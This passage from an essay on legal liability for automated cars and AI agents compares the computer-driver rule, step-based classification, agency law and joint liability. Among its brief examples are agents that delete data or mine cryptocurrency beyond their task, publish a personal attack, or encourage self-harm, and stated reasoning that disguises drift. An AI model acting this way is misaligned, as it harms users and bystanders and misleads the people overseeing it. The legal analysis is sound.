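The cost of proof matters most when the harm is small. Suppose an agent buys the wrong £400 ticket for each of 10,000 users, and an expert would charge £5,000 to examine each user's records. No user has a financial reason to sue alone, so the developer may pay nothing even though the losses total £4 million. A rule requiring refunds for purchases users had not approved would cost far less to apply. Group claims could spread the expert's fee, but only if the users' cases were similar enough.

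Court decisions also take a long time. The appeal in *Benavides* was still undecided more than seven years after the crash. An agent may change several times in a month, so a court could end up judging a version that nobody uses any more. The decision would still help with later cases if it explained a general principle, such as when a request for approval is good enough, but less so if it depended on the details of one product.

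A threshold would avoid only some of these costs. The ticket buyers would still have to show what they had asked for and what the agent bought, and they might also have to prove which mode the agent was in. The EU's directive instead reduces the cost of proof by requiring the company that holds the records to produce them or face a presumption against it. The same rule could help the ticket buyers, but the directive does not cover their losses.

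## What could replace a single line?

The EU's directive makes defects easier to prove, but several scholars would change the test for who pays. They would base liability on how the machine behaved, which step caused the harm, or which company could have prevented it. Other proposals keep an autonomy threshold but make less depend on it.

### A driver made of software

The law could treat driving software as a driver. Widen and Koopman (2024), in *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicle*, propose a statute that creates a "computer driver", which is negligent if it shows less care than an attentive, unimpaired human would in similar circumstances. The manufacturer pays for the software's negligence, and the software does not become a person. Koopman (2023), in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts*, says the comparison is with a reasonable driver, not an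 average one.

Suppose a self-driving car runs a red light and injures a cyclist, whose losses come to £8,000. To prove a defect, he might need a software expert who charges more than that. Under the computer-driver rule, he only has to prove that the car ran the light, as he would against a human driver. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023), Koopman told a Congressional hearing that product liability should be a last resort for such crashes.

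The rule applies whenever a computer has sustained control of the steering. That includes Level 2 systems such as Autopilot, so the threshold is lower than the usual one. It is also easier to identify, because it depends on what the car does rather than how it is labeled. Above the threshold, the manufacturer is responsible for the driving, but the human may still be partly to blame.

Widen and Koopman (2023), in *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, divide driving into conventional, supervisory, autonomous and testing modes. The difficult one is supervisory mode, in which the human and the computer share the work. Their rules for it are:

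- While the computer is steering, it has the duty of care, and its manufacturer is responsible for any breach.
- The duty returns to the human if she ignores a warning from the driver-monitoring system, or if the computer asks her to take over. In both cases she first has ten seconds to regain control, according to AutoVision News' *The Moral Crumple Zone*.
- For a set part of the handover, she cannot be at fault as a matter of law, whatever the evidence about her behaviour.
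- The car must monitor her effectively, and she must intervene when she reasonably ought to know that she needs to.

Widen and Koopman argue that without such limits, manufacturers could use the complexity of shared driving to defend against claims, because they could almost always find something the human might have done differently.

The woman reading her email would not be at fault for what happened at the closed lane five seconds after her car asked her to take over, but by twelve seconds she would have the duty of care. This rule resembles the British immunity, but it decides compensation instead of prosecution and does not need a minister's approval.

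The rule would also have simplified *Benavides*. The victims could have relied on the car running the stop sign, without having to prove that Tesla's design was defective. McGee could still have been at fault, because he should have known he had to brake. But a test based on steering alone would have given Tesla the duty of care even though McGee made the crash worse by pressing the accelerator, and comparative fault would have had to correct for that.

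### Where the comparison with a human fails

Some drivers need more than ten seconds to take over, and sometimes no driver could succeed. The two authors acknowledge in JURIST that a car might not ask for help until nobody could recover. A legislature could make ten seconds a minimum and let courts extend it, but drivers would then be less certain of their legal position.

It would also have to specify whether the protection ends when the driver takes the wheel. If it does, she has a reason to delay taking over, as she does under British law. If it doesn't, a driver who takes over after three seconds and carelessly hits a motorcycle two seconds later is not at fault.

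The human benchmark also gives manufacturers only a weak incentive to improve. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian in thick fog. Its radar could have detected him, but the manufacturer had not written the software to use it. A careful human would not have seen him either, so under the computer-driver rule the car was not negligent, and the pedestrian would have to bring a product liability claim and prove a defect. Strict liability would give the manufacturer a reason to write that software.

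Reason Foundation's *Missouri should not create special liability rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) argued that singling out automated vehicles was unnecessary for safety. Courts might reach something like the computer-driver rule on their own, but Widen and Koopman expect this to take a long time and produce different answers in different states.

Widen and Koopman (2023), in *Winning the Imitation Game*, also give a constitutional reason for calling the software a driver. In the United States, the federal government generally regulates vehicle equipment and the states regulate drivers. Widen and Koopman warn that replacing the driver with equipment could move decisions about liability from the states to the federal government.

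The same idea could work for some AI agents. A competent human assistant would not have committed Heyneman to a 24,000-franc sponsorship without asking, so an agent that did so would be negligent. The comparison is less useful when no human does the job in the same way. Nobody knows how carefully a reasonable person would send 50,000 individually written emails in an hour, and agents have no equivalent of the traffic code.

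### Judging the harmful step

Yao would classify the step that caused the harm instead of the whole system. The main evidence is the interaction log, a timestamped record of the user's instructions, the agent's output, its use of tools and any approvals. A court would use the log to answer four questions:

1. Did a human give the agent a goal?
2. Does a chain of stated subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step?
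3. Was the step within the agent's declared abilities and the permissions it had?
4. Did the agent take a high-risk step without confirmation, such as one that was irreversible, affected someone else or had legal consequences?

The answers place the step in one of three types of interaction, each with its own legal doctrine. The second type has two forms.

| Type of interaction | Example | Doctrine | Who is likely to be liable |
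|---|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use | A user controls each edit to a document | Product defects and failure to warn | The developer, if the tool is defective |
| Collaboration: the agent pursues the user's goal | An agent arranges a speaking slot | The control test for independent contractors | The user, for methods she controlled or knowingly approved; otherwise the developer or deployer |
| Collaboration: the user follows the agent's advice | A lawyer cites cases that an AI found | Professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation | The professional, if she skipped the checks; the developer, if the product hid its uncertainty |
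| Autonomous drift | A companion chatbot begins to encourage self-harm | An employee's "frolic", combined with strict product liability | The developer |

Suppose a shop owner's coding agent deleted a week of orders while repairing her checkout page. If the log shows that it deleted them to make room for a test, the deletion was a means to her goal, even though she hadn't authorised it. This would count as collaboration, and her liability would depend on whether she controlled or approved the method. If the agent had instead started mining cryptocurrency on her computer, it would have been pursuing a new goal. That would be autonomous drift, and the developer would be strictly liable.

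The agent's autonomy level could be the same in both cases. One incident can also contain several types. In the case of the agent that published a personal attack on a software maintainer, Yao treats the original instructions as collaboration but the writing of the attack as closer to drift. Publishing it without review raises a separate question about the agent's design.

The categories come from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people act together by fitting their plans to one another's. Yao uses this account to help identify when an AI agent stopped following a plan that its user could reasonably have endorsed, and does not claim that the agent truly shares a plan with the user.

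### A duty to ask first

The fourth question gives developers a duty they can build into their products. Before any high-risk action, the agent must describe the action and get the user's agreement. Yao's high-risk actions include those that are irreversible, affect other people, involve significant sums or have legal consequences.

Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex can already ask before technically risky operations, such as running a command or connecting to a network. But an agent may need approval to delete a temporary file and not to send an email that accepts a contract, because sending email is technically routine. Yao wants agents to pause before legally significant actions as well as technically risky ones. An agent that runs for weeks would also have to check periodically that it was still doing what the user wanted, since permission given on the first day is little evidence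 of what she wants a month later.

Yao also proposes that agents disclose their sources and uncertainty. In the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and defended them after others questioned whether they existed. Under the proposal, the lawyers would be mainly responsible if ChatGPT had labelled the citations as unverified, but the developer might be liable if ChatGPT had presented them as genuine search results.

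Confirmation works only if people read the requests, and the experiments on approval suggest that they often don't. Yao recognises that users may start approving requests out of habit and calls for experiments to test the safeguards. For now, the duty is easier to justify as a way to make developers design better pauses than as a way to prove that a user who clicked "yes" accepted the risk.

### Logs that the defendant keeps

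The company being sued will often hold the log. Yao would treat missing or selectively kept records as evidence of a defective design, and let courts shift the burden of proof to the company that controlled the records. This would have helped the victims in *Benavides*, who spent more than a year trying to get Tesla's crash data.

A complete log can still mislead. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) notes that the reasoning an agent writes down may not reflect how it works. This makes answers to the second question less reliable, because they depend partly on the agent's stated subgoals. A developer could train its agents to give a plausible reason linking every action to the user's request. Some cases of drift, for which the developer is strictly liable, would then look like collaboration. Courts should therefore give more weight to what an agent did and what it had permission to do than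 to its explanations.

### Contractors and employees

The comparison with human workers is difficult because nobody can sue an AI agent, which has no money. Someone who hires an independent builder is generally not liable for the builder's methods, because she chose the result but not how to achieve it. If the builder's scaffolding falls on a neighbour's car, the neighbour can still sue the builder. When an AI agent causes the harm, someone else has to be the defendant.

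Yao would hold the developer or deployer liable, comparing it to a company that gives a contractor dangerous tools and sets no limits on their use. However, a company that sells sound scaffolding is not normally liable if a builder puts it up badly. The developer's liability therefore requires a separate finding that its product lacked reasonable safeguards. The contractor analogy helps to decide whether to release the user from liability, but not who should be liable instead.

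It might also release the shop owner too easily. Kolt cites a warning that if liability depends on control, people who operate AI programs could avoid liability by failing to control them. The owner might then be safer if she never looked at what her agent was doing. Yao limits this by allowing a court to blame a user who knowingly gave an agent unlimited authority to spend or make contracts, but a user who thought little about the agent's authority might still escape liability.

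The employment analogy has the same gap. An employer is not liable when a delivery driver abandons his route to visit a friend and causes a crash. Lawyers call this a "frolic", and the driver remains liable. An AI agent that drifts from its task has no private errands and no money to pay damages. Calling its behaviour a frolic explains why its user might owe nothing, but it doesn't explain the developer's strict liability, which again comes from product law.

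Yao accepts that nobody has tested the framework against court decisions, and that it does not guarantee compensation if the responsible party cannot pay.

### Who could have prevented it, and who can pay

Kolt starts by considering each party's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to compensate for it. Relevant facts include who had seen the safety tests, who could change the agent's design or operation, and who had the money and expertise to act. If courts instead looked mainly for the most blameworthy party, everyone who designed, supplied or used the agent could cite its autonomy to deflect blame.

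This is close to Hirschoff and Calabresi's search for the cheapest cost avoider, with ability to pay added. The party best placed to prevent a harm may not be able to pay for it. Suppose a small company with £50,000 in assets builds an agent on a large laboratory's model, removes the approval step and causes £400,000 of harm. The small company was better placed to prevent the harm, but making it liable would leave victims £350,000 short. The laboratory is better able to pay, but if it were liable instead, the small company would have little reason to restore the approval step.

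Kolt does not propose a formula for weighing a company's ability to prevent harm against its ability to pay compensation. A court that relied on wealth alone would penalise large developers for other companies' decisions. Compulsory insurance could resolve much of the conflict, because a small company that was able to prevent the harm could then also pay for it.

Kolt draws further on agency law to address when liability should arise. In American law, a person who acts through a human agent can be liable for carelessness in choosing, training or supervising that agent. A similar rule could apply to the businesses that design, deploy and supervise AI agents. A company that chose an unreliable agent or left it unsupervised could then be liable even if it had not ordered the harmful act.

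Agency law also limits this liability to foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts whether that limit suits agents whose behaviour is hard to predict. Removing it would help victims but make developers' liability harder to estimate. Another rule requires more care from a specialist than from a generalist. Applying that rule to AI could discourage the best-funded developers from making specialised agents, and leave medical or legal products to companies with less money to spend on safety.

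### Adjusting the law that exists

Herbosch (2025) is sceptical that AI needs a new liability system, and argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that existing tort law, including negligence and product liability, can handle AI agents with targeted refinements. The article covers partly supervised systems as well as fully autonomous ones, so a claim would not depend on whether the agent crossed an autonomy threshold.

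It can be hard to prove that the AI caused the harm. Herbosch compares this with medical malpractice, where it may be uncertain whether better treatment would have cured the patient. In such cases, some courts compensate the patient for the lost chance of recovery. If a hospital's AI missed a tumour and this reduced a patient's chance of survival from 60% to 30%, a court could award damages for the lost 30 percentage points without deciding whether the patient would otherwise have lived.

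Another refinement is to classify inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. In the United States, a maker is liable for manufacturing defects, such as a crack in a glass bottle, even if it took every care. A claimant would therefore not have to propose a better design for the AI. But a court can compare a cracked bottle with a sound one from the same factory, and it couldn't make that comparison for a model because every copy has the same training data. The court would need some other way to decide what data were adequate, and the parties would probably argue about that instead of about a better design.

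*Automatorts* (Talley, 2019) offers some economic support for relying on familiar law. In its model of accidents involving both human and automated drivers, several existing negligence-based rules could handle the interaction between the two. That result is little help in estimating what those rules cost to use in practice. The cyclist with an £8,000 claim would still struggle to pay for an expert, so Herbosch's approach works best for large losses or where courts also make evidence easier to obtain.

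### A presumption instead of a switch

A legislature could keep an autonomy threshold but let either side rebut the result. Above the threshold, the developer would be liable unless it proved that the user was responsible. Below it, the user would be liable unless she proved that the system was responsible.

In a hypothetical set of 100 equally costly accidents, the evidence shows that the system caused 60 and the user caused 20, and nobody can tell what caused the other 20.

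| Rule | Developer pays above the line | Developer pays below the line | Accidents avoided by moving below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp switch | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Presumption | 80 | 60 | 20 |

Under the presumption, the threshold determines liability only for accidents that the evidence cannot explain, so a developer gains much less by labelling its product just below the threshold. However, the parties have to investigate the other 80 accidents, which a sharp switch would have settled immediately.

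The presumption also affects who keeps good records. A developer that has to disprove its own liability needs a reliable log. Below the autonomy threshold, the user has to prove her case, so the developer benefits from poor evidence. A presumption should therefore come with a duty to preserve and disclose records at every level of autonomy.

### A grace period

The ten seconds in the computer-driver proposal make the line less abrupt when control passes to the human. A legislature could add a similar period to almost any other rule. The period would help most if the human did not automatically become liable when it ended. She could be immune for the first ten seconds, after which a court would consider whether a reasonable person in her position would have regained control. The driver who needed 12 seconds to understand a complicated junction might then owe nothing.

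An AI agent can usually wait for its user's reply, so it needs a different kind of grace period. It could delay any irreversible action for an hour, even one the user has already authorised, to give her time to cancel.

### Shares that change gradually

Another option is to divide each loss according to the user's control. On a five-level scale, the user's share might fall from 100% to 75%, 50%, 25% and 0%. Moving a product by one level would then shift a quarter of the loss instead of all of it, but the parties could dispute four boundaries rather than one.

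Fixed shares also weaken everyone's reason to be careful. In the earlier worked example, the cheapest outcome was for the user to check the system and the developer to test it, each spending £2,000 a year. If the developer is already testing, the user's checks prevent £3,000 of expected harm, so she will check only if she bears at least two-thirds of the loss. If the user is already checking, the developer's tests prevent £4,000 of expected harm, so it will test only if it bears at least half.

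No fixed division of the loss makes both the user and the developer take care, because the user would have to bear two-thirds of it and the developer half, which add up to more than the whole. Under an equal split, the user would not check, because she would spend £2,000 to save £1,500. Only the developer would test, and the total cost would be £6,000 a year, the same as under the sharp switch.

Shares based on each party's fault, as in ordinary negligence, can avoid this problem, although a court has to investigate what each party did.

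### Paying the victim first

Joint liability would extend the EU directive's approach to any user or developer who was partly responsible. The victim could recover full compensation from any one of them, who could then seek contributions from the others. The victim would not have to wait while they argued about a handover or an approval.

Joint liability mainly changes who bears the loss when a responsible party can't pay. In *Benavides*, leaving aside McGee's settlement, full joint liability would have let the victims collect all $129 million of their compensation from Tesla. Tesla could then have pursued McGee for about $86 million, which few drivers could pay.

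This gives developers a reason to care whether their customers are careless. A developer might monitor users more closely, restrict risky features or require customers to carry insurance. It might also refuse to supply people who can't get insurance, or raise prices for all customers to cover the cost of the careless ones.

Insurance can compensate victims without proof that anyone was at fault. Britain does this through the car's insurer. Newly Possible's *Model State Automated Driving Law*, a template for American states, would require the company providing the driving system to carry additional insurance that covers injuries regardless of fault.

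### Comparing the alternatives

| Rule | Certainty beforehand | Incentives | Who must prove what | Handovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer driver (Widen and Koopman) | Good for ordinary traffic violations | Manufacturer matches a careful human but has less reason to do better | Victim proves careless driving, not a software defect | Ten seconds to regain control |
| Harmful step (Yao) | Moderate, if the duty to ask is clear | Developer adds confirmations and keeps logs | Claimant relies on the log; the burden can shift if it is incomplete | Court classifies each step separately |
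| Prevention and resources (Kolt) | Low, because the factors have no fixed weights | Good if the party best able to prevent harm can also pay | Unsettled | No special rule |
| Adjusted tort law (Herbosch) | Low until courts decide more cases | Good if courts judge care accurately | Victim proves carelessness or a defect, and causation | Court decides what was reasonable |
| Rebuttable presumption | Moderate | Developer gains less from choosing a lower level | The party presumed liable proves otherwise | Hard to rebut without precise records |
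| Grace period | High while it lasts | Developer has a reason to warn early | Records show when the warning came | Protects the human, but may be too short |
| Graduated shares | High if a schedule fixes them | Weak for both parties | Either side proves the level of control | Shares may change during one event |
| Joint liability with recourse | High for the victim, lower for defendants | Developer has a reason to control or insure its users | Victim proves that the defendant was partly responsible | Victim need not wait for the dispute |

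Some of these rules address different issues and can be combined. Joint liability determines whom the victim can collect from, but the user and the developer still need a rule for dividing the loss. For cars, that rule could be the computer-driver standard with its ten-second protection. For agents, it could be Yao's questions about the harmful step, with a presumption against whichever company failed to keep the log.

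A combination would be harder to write and explain than a single line, but it could let the parties settle small claims cheaply and save detailed investigation for large ones. If an agent bought the wrong £400 ticket, the developer could refund it under a presumption without anyone examining the log. If the agent deleted a company's accounts, both sides would have enough at stake to justify investigating why.
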